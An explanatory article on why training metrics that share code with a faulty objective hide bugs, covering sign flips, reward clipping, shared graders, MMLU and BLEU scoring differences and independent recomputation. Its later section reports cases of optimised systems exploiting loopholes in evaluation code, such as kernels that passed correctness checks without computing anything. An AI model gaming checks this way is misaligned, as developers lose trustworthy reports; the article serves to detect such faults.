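# Training metrics computed by the same code as a faulty objective

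## How a training run computes its objective and its metrics

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps until its outputs score well. A large model has billions of weights and a run can last for weeks, so developers judge the run by a few logged numbers, called metrics, such as the loss, the mean reward and the accuracy. They usually follow these on a dashboard, a page of charts updated every few steps.

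Training code often computes metrics and the training signal with the same functions. This is convenient and mostly harmless, but it becomes a problem when one of those functions contains a mistake. The implemented objective (what the code computes and optimises) then differs from the intended objective (what the developers want training to aim at) without the developers knowing. Training improves the implemented objective, and a metric computed by the same faulty code will show that improvement as progress.

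### Loss, gradient and update

In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer. The loss measures how far the model's output is from that answer, so lower is better. A common loss for classification is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss on an example is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

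For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The optimiser is the part of the program that moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the manual of a widely used training loop, lists the steps of the cycle in order: run the model forward, calculate the loss, work the gradients back through the model, and update the weights.

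Metrics are computed alongside this cycle. According to Keras' *Training & evaluation with the built-in methods*, a guide to another popular library, a user must supply a loss function and an optimiser, and may add metrics. Its sample output on test data shows a loss of 0.1670 and an accuracy of 0.9489. People find the accuracy easier to read, since it means the model got about 95 answers in 100 right. The optimiser can make little use of accuracy, because a tiny change to one weight rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. Training therefore uses the loss as a proxy for accuracy.

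Keras' *Metrics* defines a metric as a function whose result is not used in training, and adds that any loss function may serve as a metric. So a number is a metric because of how people use it, whichever code computed it.

Developers also keep some examples, called the validation set, out of training. They compute metrics on it to check whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its training examples. A wrong formula gives wrong numbers on the validation set as well as on the training examples, so using a validation set does not correct the error.

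### Reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and a grader scores it, so training does not require a correct output for each input. The score is called the reward, and higher is better. The grader may be a short program or another model. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. In practice, it assigns a probability to each possible output and samples one according to those probabilities.

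The *Quickstart* in the manual for nano-verl, a reinforcement-learning library for language models, describes a training run on school mathematics. The policy learns about mathematics in that run only through a grader that searches the model's text for a final answer after four hash signs and compares it with the reference solution. The grader returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one.

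Policy-gradient methods turn such scores into weight updates. They raise the probability of outputs that scored high and lower the probability of outputs that scored low, and OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes this as continuing until the policy is optimal. "Optimal" here means optimal for the reward that the code computes. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation in the same course, implements the idea in one line:

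loss = −mean(log-probability of the action × weight)

Each action is weighted by the return, the sum of all rewards in its attempt. Programmers call the resulting quantity a loss because the optimiser minimises it, but it does not measure performance. After the first update on a batch of data, it can keep falling while the policy gets worse. "The loss function means nothing," OpenAI writes, and advises readers to care only about the average return.

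The same thing happens with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the code converts each answer's reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones receive a positive advantage and the wrong ones an equally large negative advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the printed loss can be zero while the weights are changing. A user who saw this posted the question *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, with a log in which the reward and gradient norm were nonzero.

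The mean reward is the remaining metric to watch, and it averages the same scores that determine the updates. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the user supplies one or more reward functions. The trainer computes the advantages from their output and logs the average of that output as "reward" during both training and evaluation.

### The branch point

Stripped of detail, a training loop looks like this:

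```
repeat:
    batch   = load_and_prepare(data)
    outputs = model(batch)
    score   = grade(outputs, batch)      # the loss or the reward
    # ---------- branch point ----------
    log(mean(score))                     # metric: the logged number
    update(model, score)                 # objective: gradient and new weights
```

The chain of functions through which data passes on the way to a given number is that number's code path. The logged mean and the weight update have the first three lines of the loop in common. Their branch point is the last step they share, here the computation of `score`. Where a bug sits in relation to this point decides what the log can reveal:

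- A bug before the branch point corrupts objective and metric together.
- A bug after the branch point on the objective's side can show in the metric, because the log still measures the right quantity while the optimiser works on a wrong one.
- A bug after the branch point on the metric's side raises a false alarm (or, with bad luck, makes a poor run look good), while the training itself is sound.

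A metric whose code path includes the part of the objective's code in question is a shared metric.

In OpenAI's teaching example, the code adds up the rewards of an attempt and stores the sum in a single variable, `ep_ret`. It uses this sum as the weight in the loss and also adds it to the list of returns that the program prints. An error in the addition would therefore affect both the loss and the printed returns.

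Larger programs have several branch points, one for each metric. The loop in nano-verl's *PPO Ray Trainer* loads prompts, has the model generate answers, calls the reward function and attaches the scores to the batch. It then applies a KL penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. After that, it computes the advantages and updates the weights. Near the end of the step, another function computes summary metrics from the same batch. A developer could chart the mean score before the penalty or the mean reward after it. PSRL's *RLVR*, from the manual of a similar library, lists both for its dashboard, one as raw task correctness and the other as shaped reward. A mistake in the shaping step comes after the raw score branches off but before the shaped reward does, so only the shaped reward is computed with the faulty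 code. Whether a metric shares code with the objective therefore depends on which piece of code is in question.

In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, a user reported that the logged loss was much larger with gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. Such a jump may be a false alarm caused by a scaling error in the log, or it may reflect a real error in the updates, and a reader cannot tell which from the logged loss alone.

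### Why the logged number improves whatever it measures

Let J(θ) be the mean reward that the code computes when the weights have the values θ. Gradient ascent replaces θ by θ + α∇J(θ), where ∇J is the gradient of J and α is a small step size. To a first approximation J then changes by

α‖∇J(θ)‖²

which is a positive number times a square and so cannot be negative. Nothing in this depends on what J stands for. J could be the developers' intended reward, the same reward with a typing error in it, or the number of commas in the output.

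Let J* be the mean intended reward. The same step changes J* by α∇J*·∇J, which can be positive, negative or zero. It is positive where the implemented and intended objectives mostly agree. If the code flips the sign of the reward, so that J = −J*, the change is −α‖∇J*‖², and the intended reward falls at the same rate as the logged reward rises.

The argument holds only for small steps and accurate gradients. Real runs estimate the gradient from samples, so their curves are jagged, and a step size that is too large can make the logged reward fall even when the code is correct. If all answers to a prompt receive the same reward, that prompt provides no learning signal in GRPO, and Hugging Face's trainer logs how often this happens. A rising reward curve is thus some evidence that sampling, gradient computation and update work together, but no evidence that the reward is the right one.

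### Two answers and one flipped sign

Suppose a policy can give only two answers, A and B. The developers intend a reward of +1 for A and −1 for B. The policy starts by choosing each answer half the time. If p is the probability of A, the mean intended reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is zero at the start.

In a correct run, when the policy draws A, it receives +1 and the update makes A more likely. When it draws B, it receives −1 and the update makes B less likely, so both updates make the policy favor A. If the policy draws A 98% of the time by the end of the run, the log shows a mean reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

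Next, suppose a programmer flips the sign inside the grader, so that A earns −1 and B earns +1. (The 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a real case in which a code refactor flipped the reward's sign.) Every update now pushes towards B, with the same force as before. The run ends at 98% B, and the log again shows a mean reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, although the mean intended reward is −0.96.

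The two curves match at every step. Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of A as p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training uses exact gradients with a step size of 1. Over the first two steps, the share of A goes from 50% to 62% to 73% in the correct run, and from 50% to 38% to 27% in the flipped run. In both runs, the logged values are 0, 0.24 and 0.45. With sampled answers the curves would differ a little, as they also do between two correct runs with different random draws.

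Moving the flipped sign to other places in the program gives the rest of the branch-point rule:

| Where the sign flips | Final share of A | Logged mean reward | Mean intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| In the grader, before the branch point | 2% | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| In the update, on the objective's side | 2% | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| In the logging line, on the metric's side | 98% | −0.96 | 0.96 |

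A sign flip in the update could be as small as a missing minus sign in OpenAI's one-line loss. It ruins the policy, but the chart also falls, so somebody will investigate. A sign flip in the logging line makes the chart fall in the same way even though the policy is fine, and reading a dozen of the model's answers is enough to tell these two cases apart. If the sign flip is in the grader, the chart looks normal, so nobody has a reason to read the answers.

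### How code comes to be shared

Few developers decide to share code between objective and metric. It tends to happen through ordinary conveniences, of which five are common:

- The program logs the value that the loss function returns, so that one computation serves both the update and the chart.
- Training and measurement use common data preparation, as in verl's *Trainer Interface*, where a library for training language models takes separate reward functions for training and validation but only one function for assembling samples into batches.
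- The loss setting chooses the metric, as in XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, which picks a default metric to fit the objective if the user names none.
- Validation calls the training grader, or a second copy of it, as in verl's *PPO Example Architecture*, which builds both graders from the same class.
- Wrappers, which are layers of code around a simulated environment, alter the reward before the program logs it, and Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* advises users of that reinforcement-learning library to put its recording wrapper, Monitor, on before any other.

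The link between the loss setting and the metric has caused problems even when the loss had no bug. If a user asked for "accuracy" with a binary cross-entropy loss, earlier versions of Keras computed binary accuracy, even in a task with ten classes. Binary accuracy scores each of the ten outputs separately as a yes or a no, so a model that outputs "no" for every class scores 90%. According to Keras' *Model training APIs*, the current library selects one of three accuracy functions based on the shapes of the targets and the model's output. The metric therefore no longer depends on the name of the loss, but the shape of the targets still depends on data preparation that the loss also uses.

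Metrics with different names on a dashboard may be computed by the same code. In PSRL, the user writes one scoring function that returns both a training score and an accuracy. If that function misreads the model's final answer, both values can be wrong in the same way, and each will still look like evidence that the other is correct.

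## The case for one implementation for both training and measurement

Training and measurement often share code for convenience, but there are also good engineering reasons to write each formula once and use it everywhere. A second version takes time to write and maintain, and when the two versions give different numbers, somebody has to find out why. Most of the evidence comes from engineers writing about other problems, such as keeping a product's predictions consistent or comparing language models fairly, but their experience still helps in judging how much work a separate metric takes.

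### Checking that the optimiser works

A small step should lower a loss L by about α‖∇L‖², by the same reasoning as for the mean reward J, and developers can use this to test the optimiser. For example, a model with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)² has a loss of 4 and a gradient of −4 at w = 1, so a step size of 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.16. The step moves w to 1.04 and the loss to 3.842, a drop of 0.158. If the loss had fallen by half as much, or had risen, the gradient or the update would be wrong.

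The test needs the logged number to come from the function whose gradient the optimiser follows. A language model's loss has one value for each token (a word or part of a word), and the code must combine these values into a single number. verl has more than one mode for doing so and by default averages over all tokens. Suppose training uses that average, while a separately written metric averages within each answer first and then across answers. A single update could have this effect:

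| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, answer of 10 tokens | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Loss per token, answer of 90 tokens | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Average over tokens (optimised) | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| Average over answers (logged) | 1.50 | 1.65 |

The optimiser worked correctly, yet the logged loss went up. Both ways of averaging are defensible, but a developer who sees only the last row cannot tell whether the optimiser is broken or the logged loss is averaged differently.

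A separate implementation for measurement also has to reproduce details that are easy to miss. In verl, a single function computes the policy objective and its related metrics. If the user spreads the model over many processors with FSDP, verl computes gradients directly from the loss that its averaging function returns. With Megatron, another system for doing this, verl must first rescale that loss, partly by the number of small batches in an update. Anyone who rewrote the loss for logging would have to account for this difference too.

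The argument is strongest for supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the argument applies to the mean reward instead of the loss, because the loss does not measure performance. The argument shows that developers should log the optimised quantity in both settings, but it gives them no reason to log only that quantity.

### Training-serving skew

Engineers met the problem of diverging implementations long before language models, in products such as search and recommendation. These products prepare data in two places: once to train the model, and again to serve it, which means running the finished model for users. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, defines training-serving skew as a difference between performance during training and performance during serving. He gives three causes:

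- The two pipelines handle data differently.
- The data changes between training and serving.
- The model's output influences the data that the system later learns from.

Training and serving tend to end up with separate code because training processes data in large batches and can join whole tables, while a serving system has to look up what it needs for each request as it arrives. Zinkevich advises putting the results of these lookups into one readable object and using a common method to convert that object into the model's input format in both training and serving. He also advises against using two programming languages, since that makes sharing code nearly impossible.

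Zinkevich recommends saving the inputs that the model received at serving time and training on those, at least for a small fraction of examples, to check that training and serving inputs match. Google teams that made this check were sometimes surprised by the results. When the YouTube home page switched to saved inputs, its quality improved significantly and its code became simpler. Shared code would not have been enough, because the data can change too. For example, a table of comment counts may have different entries by the time the model serves a request.

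Evaluation code can drift in the same way. The mathematics grader described earlier looks for a final answer after four hash signs. If the developers switch to another answer format and update the training grader but forget the separate evaluation script, the training reward will keep rising while the separately measured accuracy falls to zero, even though nothing is wrong with the model. A team that gets several false alarms like this will start to ignore them.

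The reinforcement learning library verl uses one program to generate the policy's answers and another to compute the gradients. This makes generation faster, but the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even though both use the policy's weights, so verl needs extra code to correct for the mismatch. *Config Explanation* (2026), in verl's manual, describes this "rollout correction". One form of it multiplies a token's contribution to the update by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, capped at 2 in the manual's example. If the training program gives a token a probability of 30% and the generating program gives it 20%, the multiplier is 1.5. If the generating program gives it 10%, the ratio is 3 and the cap reduces the multiplier to 2.

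However, the analogy between serving and measurement is imperfect. Engineers mostly want consistency in serving, because a model trained on oddly computed inputs may work well as long as the serving code computes them the same way, but a metric should reveal the oddity. Reused code can also bring old assumptions into a place where they are wrong. Google copied a pipeline that ranked fresh posts to build another product in which older posts still mattered, and the copy kept dropping the older posts. Zinkevich himself advises teams to compare their pipeline's statistics, where possible, with those for the same data processed elsewhere.

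### One test and three scoring programs

Two programs can also disagree when neither has drifted or broken. This happened with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. In 2023 a public ranking of language models, the Open LLM Leaderboard, gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores than Meta's own paper did. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three scoring programs on the same eight models. They were the original code from the test's creators at Berkeley, the code from Stanford's HELM project, and the program the leaderboard used, the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

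The prompts differed slightly. The Harness left out the opening line that names the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options, for instance. The scoring rules differed more:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable of the four as the model's answer.
- HELM takes the token that the model would actually write next, whatever it is, and checks whether it is the correct letter.
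- The Harness, in the version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

If a model's most probable next token is the word "Zygote" and the correct letter comes second, the original code gives the model a point and HELM does not. Under the Harness rule, every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the program corrects for length.

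Hugging Face obtained these scores, in percent:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Scores from the original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points. The Harness scores LLaMA-65B almost 15 points lower than the original code does and Falcon-7B almost 10 points higher, and it moves Falcon-40B from third place to first. Hugging Face imagines someone who reproduces LLaMA-65B perfectly, scores it with the Harness and concludes that the training went wrong. Developers who monitor a training run with a separately written metric could make the same mistake.

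Not all of the gap was harmless, though. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the Harness version behind the leaderboard had a fault in tokenization (splitting text into tokens), and that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average. If that is right, the disagreement with the published scores also helped people find a bug.

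To standardise scores, contributors to the Harness changed its MMLU code to match the original's numbers, and Hugging Face later told users that it had updated all the leaderboard's scores. But developers kept reporting MMLU scores with their own prompting methods. In response, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported results that use simple, standard prompts, and published every raw prompt and prediction. A common scoring program makes models comparable even if it is somewhat wrong, because an error that lowers every model's score by 3 points leaves the ranking unchanged. Anyone who distrusts the program can rescore the published predictions.

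### One grader in reinforcement-learning libraries

Current reinforcement-learning libraries often use one grader for both training and validation. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes tools for training models, gives the clearest reason. "RL environments and agent evals are basically the same thing," it writes, and it objects that most open-source projects treat them as separate. Its library, verifiers, packages each task as an "environment", which contains a dataset of prompts, a harness that controls how the model interacts with the task, and a rubric of reward functions. Developers can use the same package for training, standalone evaluation and synthetic data generation. The company also has a practical reason to package an environment only once, since a realistic one can be complex software with its own dependencies and versions. *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026) still describes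 the library as a tool for environments "to train and evaluate LLMs".

An earlier version of verl had a trainer that took separate reward functions for training and validation. The current manual describes a single setting for a custom reward function and none for validation alone. A separate program for scoring saved answers has a setting of the same name, which a user could point at other code. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* likewise logs the output of the same reward functions during training and evaluation.

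verl's maintainers do not appear to have argued for this choice on principle. Ding, in *Reward Loop* (2026), describes the library's default reward code and gives efficiency, flexibility and ease of use as its aims, without discussing validation. A comment in the training loop shown in verl's older documentation says that "currently, we only support validation using the reward_function", which reads more like a limitation than a recommendation. The sister project for image-generating models has inherited the design. In verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.trainer.diffusion.ray_diffusion_trainer* (2026), the validation routine sends images to the trainer's own reward manager when a reward model has to score them, and reads out the scores with a function imported from verl.

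Using the same grader for training and validation makes differences between their rewards easier to explain. In verl's example settings, the two share a grader but use different prompt files and sampling methods. Training samples answers according to the policy's probabilities, while validation takes the most probable token each time. If the mean reward is 0.80 in training and 0.62 in validation, the developers can look for the cause in the prompts or the sampling. With two graders, part of the 0.18 gap might only reflect one grader being stricter about answer format.

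### What agreement leaves open

A developer who keeps one implementation has to concede that agreement between two metrics it computes is not evidence that it is correct. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the grader is faulty. The training reward and the validation score both come from that grader, so they will rise together whether or not it is faulty. Seeing them agree should leave the developer's estimate at 10%.

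A separate grader could change that estimate, but harmless disagreements make it less useful. Suppose it would agree with a faulty training grader one time in five and always agree with a correct one. Agreement would then lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%, and disagreement would prove that there was one. If two correct graders instead agree only half the time, agreement lowers the chance to about 4% and disagreement raises it only to 15%. The figures are invented, but they show how the MMLU episode supports the case for shared code, because a second grader that often disagrees for harmless reasons provides little evidence about whether the first is faulty.

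A metric that shares the objective's code cannot independently check the objective. In one of Ding's examples, a language model judges each answer, and the code converts the last paragraph of its reply into a whole number. If the conversion fails, the score is 0, so a correct answer gets no reward when the judge replies "Score: 1" instead of "1". If the judge does this mostly for long answers, the policy will learn to keep its answers short, and a validation score from the same function will show the change as an improvement.

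## The case for computing metrics separately, and how it is done

Suppose a grader gives a correct answer and an incorrect one the same score. Any average or chart computed from those scores will treat the two answers alike, because the scores don't record the difference. To detect the error, a program has to compute a metric from the answers themselves, without using the grader's code.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with automatic checkers and derives limits on what developers can detect from a checker's scores alone. In its experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

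A metric can bypass one of the objective's functions and still share others, so it matters where in the code a developer takes the measurement. Developers can learn from established practices, although people adopted these mostly to make results comparable and only partly to catch bugs.

### Atari scores before clipping

Much reinforcement-learning research uses Atari 2600 games. The policy receives the screen image and chooses joystick moves, and its reward is the change in the game's score. The highest possible score is 10 in Surround but 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Since large rewards produce large gradients, a step size that suits one game can be useless in another.

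In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih et al. (2013) counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 so that they could use the same settings for seven games. They clipped rewards this way only during training, and evaluated the policies on the unmodified games.

Clipping changes the objective. A clipped policy maximises how often it is rewarded instead of how much, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out. In Ms. Pac-Man, they put a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at 100 to 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. Two invented policies show what this does to a chart:

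| | Pellets eaten | Ghosts eaten, at 400 points each | Clipped total | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Policy B | 80 | 4 | 84 | 3,600 |

A developer who watches the clipped total will prefer policy A, and one who watches the game score will prefer policy B.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared a policy trained on clipped rewards with one trained on the actual rewards, which were rescaled adaptively. They measured both by the unclipped game score, over 100 episodes (attempts at the game) of up to 30 minutes each. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped policy did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the unclipped policy learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In some other games, the clipped policy scored higher. In Time Pilot, for example, it shot at anything that moved and collected more points in the long run than the unclipped policy, which went after the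 mothership. The unclipped method did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. Since changing the objective may or may not do harm, the unclipped score is needed to tell whether it has.

Clipping is deliberate, but a bug in the clipping step would show up in the same way. Suppose a programmer replaces every nonzero reward with 1, forgetting the minus sign for losses. The clipped total will rise as the policy learns to lose points quickly, while the game score falls. The reported score is taken before the clipping step, so comparing the two exposes errors in that step and everything after it, but not errors in how the program reads the score from the game, which affect both numbers.

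### The Monitor wrapper

Stable-Baselines3 has the same branch point in its code. Each reward passes outwards through the wrappers around a game to the policy, and the Monitor wrapper records the total reward and length of every episode at its own layer. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_util*, the function that prepares Atari games puts Monitor directly around the game and the preprocessing wrapper outside it, so Monitor records the rewards before the preprocessing wrapper can change them.

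The evaluation function in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation* checks whether Monitor is present. If it is, the function reports Monitor's totals. Otherwise, it adds up the rewards from the outermost layer and warns the user that other wrappers may have modified them.

The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a policy with three lives hits 60 targets worth 10 points each: 30 in its first life, 20 in its second and 10 in its third. A wrapper clips each reward to 1 and signals the end of an episode whenever the policy loses a life. With Monitor around the game, the function reports one episode of 600 points. Without Monitor, it reports three episodes with an average reward of 20.

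However, the function checks only that Monitor is among the wrappers, not where it is. If a developer puts Monitor on last, outside the clipping wrapper, it records the clipped rewards and the user sees no warning. Putting Monitor innermost can also cause problems. The library's documentation warns of undesired behaviour if a wrapper such as a time limit sits outside Monitor. The evaluation function counts an episode only once Monitor has recorded its end, so an episode cut short by an outer time limit is left out of the average.

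Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends a separate test environment, usually with 5 to 20 episodes per evaluation, and reminds users to check its wrappers. This matters because a test environment with the same wrappers as the training environment draws its own random numbers but runs the same code, so a faulty wrapper will change the rewards in both.

### Translations scored as finished text

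Machine translation is an example from outside reinforcement learning. Its most common automatic score, BLEU, measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A program must first split both texts into tokens. Translation systems also split and simplify text for training, and researchers often scored their models against references they had prepared in their own way.

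Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much this matters. He took the output of one translation system from a 2017 competition, processed the output and the references in four ways, and obtained these scores:

| Preparation of the text | English to Finnish | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common tokeniser, run by the user | 22.2 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
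| The same, with compound words split | 22.6 | 26.1 | 31.7 |
| The same tokeniser, with rare words replaced by "UNK" | 25.4 | 26.5 | 31.4 |
| The competition's own tokenisation | 22.0 | 26.6 | 33.0 |

The translations are the same in every row. Even without the "UNK" row, the scores differ by up to 1.8 points, which is more than the improvement that many papers report. The "UNK" row imitates a mistake that a researcher could plausibly make. Many older systems had a limited vocabulary and wrote "UNK" for any word outside it. If the researcher's code makes the same replacement in the reference, the two "UNK"s match, and the system gets credit for a word it could not translate. Post had made a similar mistake in an early version of his workflow, which processed the reference and changed his scores by half a point.

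His tool, sacreBLEU, takes the translation as ordinary finished text. It downloads the reference itself, applies its own tokenisation and prints a line recording the settings. Because the user's preparation code doesn't process the reference, an "UNK" in the output is now compared with a real word and lowers the score, as it should. The fault is visible whether the "UNK" came from the model or from the code that turned its tokens back into text, though the tool can't distinguish between the two.

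Post wanted to make scores comparable between research groups, which is also a main argument for shared code. Computing metrics separately is compatible with that aim here because many groups can share one scorer that sits outside their own training code.

A separate scorer can also be wrong. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) scores a sequence of glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "GERN1*". The asterisk is part of the label, but sacreBLEU's default tokenisation splits it off as a separate token. The seven labels in the output become 11 tokens and the ten in the reference become 16, and the extra asterisks match one another. The score is 25.61 with this setting and 10.18 with tokenisation switched off, as recommended for glosses.

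### Recomputing a metric step by step

Developers can apply the same idea to any training run by independent recomputation, which means computing a metric again from saved raw outputs with code that reuses none of the training code under test. Raw outputs are the text, actions or predictions that the model produced, before any scoring, clipping or parsing. For the mathematics grader described earlier, the procedure would go like this:

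1. Write the intended objective in words, with its sign and units. For example: "the share of problems, from 0 to 1, in which the final answer equals the reference solution; higher is better".
2. Save the raw outputs together with the prompt, the training step and the reward that entered the update.
3. Write a second scorer from the sentence in step 1. It imports nothing from the training code, including the functions that load data and extract answers.
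4. Before training, run both scorers on reference cases, a few inputs and outputs whose correct score or ranking people fixed in advance.
5. Also before training, decide how much disagreement will stop the run.
6. During training, draw random samples of the saved outputs and compare the two scores for each output.
7. If the disagreement passes the limit, find out which side is wrong before changing either.

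The program for step 6 can be very short:

```
# imports nothing from the training code
saved  = read("raw_outputs")        # text, reference solution, logged reward
sample = draw_at_random(saved, 400)
gaps   = [second_score(r.text, r.solution) - r.logged_reward
          for r in sample]
print(share_nonzero(gaps), mean(gaps), largest_size(gaps))
```

The units in step 1 often expose impossible values even before a second scorer exists. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make programs for Nvidia chips run 10 to 100 times as fast. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that the company later apologised for loopholes in its evaluation code that the system had exploited. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which revises a benchmark for such programs, lists similar exploits.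 For instance, a program that computed nothing could pass the correctness test because the evaluation code read the program's output from a reused region of memory. The lab adds a guideline for checking whether a claimed speed is plausible. If a chip can perform at most 10^14 operations per second, a task of 10^12 operations takes at least 0.01 seconds, so a reader can reject a logged time of 0.001 seconds without reading the timing code.

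Step 2 fails if the program saves its outputs only after processing them. In the earlier example of a language model acting as judge, the code turned the reply "Score: 1" into a 0 because it expected a bare number. Someone who saw only the 0 in the saved file would think the answer was wrong, but they could spot the mistake if the file contained the judge's full reply.

Comparing output by output, as in step 6, matters because opposite errors cancel in an average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two error rates: the share ρ₀ of wrong answers that it accepts and the share ρ₁ of correct answers that it rejects. If a share p of all answers is correct, the logged mean reward q is

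q = p(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − p)ρ₀

Suppose half the answers are correct and both of the checker's error rates are 10%. The logged mean is then q = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, which equals the true accuracy, even though the checker scored one answer in ten wrongly and the policy learned from those errors.

The same formula lets a developer correct the logged mean once a sample has given estimates of the two rates:

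p = (q − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a logged mean of 0.73 means that 80% of answers are actually correct, since (0.73 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80. Cai and colleagues use corrections of this kind in the training updates themselves. An "appeals" step in their system estimates during training how often the checker rejects correct answers.

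An average can also hide a few very large gaps. One example is the mismatch, described earlier, between the token probabilities of the program that generates the answers and those of the program that computes the gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers among the causes. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap in log-probability batch by batch. The mean gap was small, but for some tokens the gap came close to 1.0, meaning one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

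The gaps harmed training. The same study trained a model of 30 billion weights twice, once with the usual generating program and once with one that reproduced the training program's probabilities exactly. The training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the usual program, but reached 0.753 with the exact one. A developer who looked only at the mean gap could easily have dismissed the mismatch as rounding error, so the short program above also prints the largest gap.

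### Ten reference pairs

Reference cases are often pairs of outputs, one of which people judged better than the other. Both scorers should give the better output the higher score.

Suppose the logged reward carries no information about quality. It then ranks each pair correctly with probability 1/2, like a coin toss, and the chance that it ranks ten pairs correctly is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%. If the reward is correct except for a flipped sign, it ranks all ten wrongly. A grader that gives every output the same score produces ten ties, which should count as failures. So ten pairs, which a person can write in an afternoon, separate a sound reward from three serious faults.

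Ten pairs are much less effective at detecting partial faults. A reward that ranks 90% of all pairs correctly has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of ranking all ten correctly. A developer needs 29 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the pairs test different things. If the grader actually measures length, and the better answer is the longer one in all ten pairs, the grader will pass with a perfect result. If the better answer is the shorter one in five of the pairs, the same grader gets those five wrong. Across the pairs, quality should therefore not correlate with features such as the answer's length, format or position.

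Ranking pairs of reference cases reveals some errors of scale but not others. In Ms. Pac-Man, comparing one eaten ghost with one eaten pellet would reveal clipping, because the clipped rewards are equal. But a reward that is 100 times too large still ranks every pair correctly, so some reference cases also need an exact expected score.

Running the reference cases through the grader alone won't reveal a sign flip in a later step, such as the one that subtracts the KL penalty. Developers should run them through every step that computes the reward used in the update, and again after each change to the code. Before the run starts, they would then have a good chance of noticing a refactor that flips the reward's sign, like the one in the 2019 case mentioned earlier.

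People tend to write the test cases they can think of, and a program can help them find others. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing a grader before training, which means feeding it large numbers of automatically generated or altered outputs. Developers then compare a permissive version of the grader with a stricter one and inspect the outputs where the two disagree. The study found that realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls led the checkers to accept whole families of wrong outputs, which simple search and reinforcement-learning methods then found and exploited.

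Some tasks have no exact answer and no easy-to-run second scorer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that related work on automatic rewards has to take the checker as given, because nobody in those fields can measure its error independently. Developers' main reference is then likely to be pairs that people have ranked.

### How many outputs to compare

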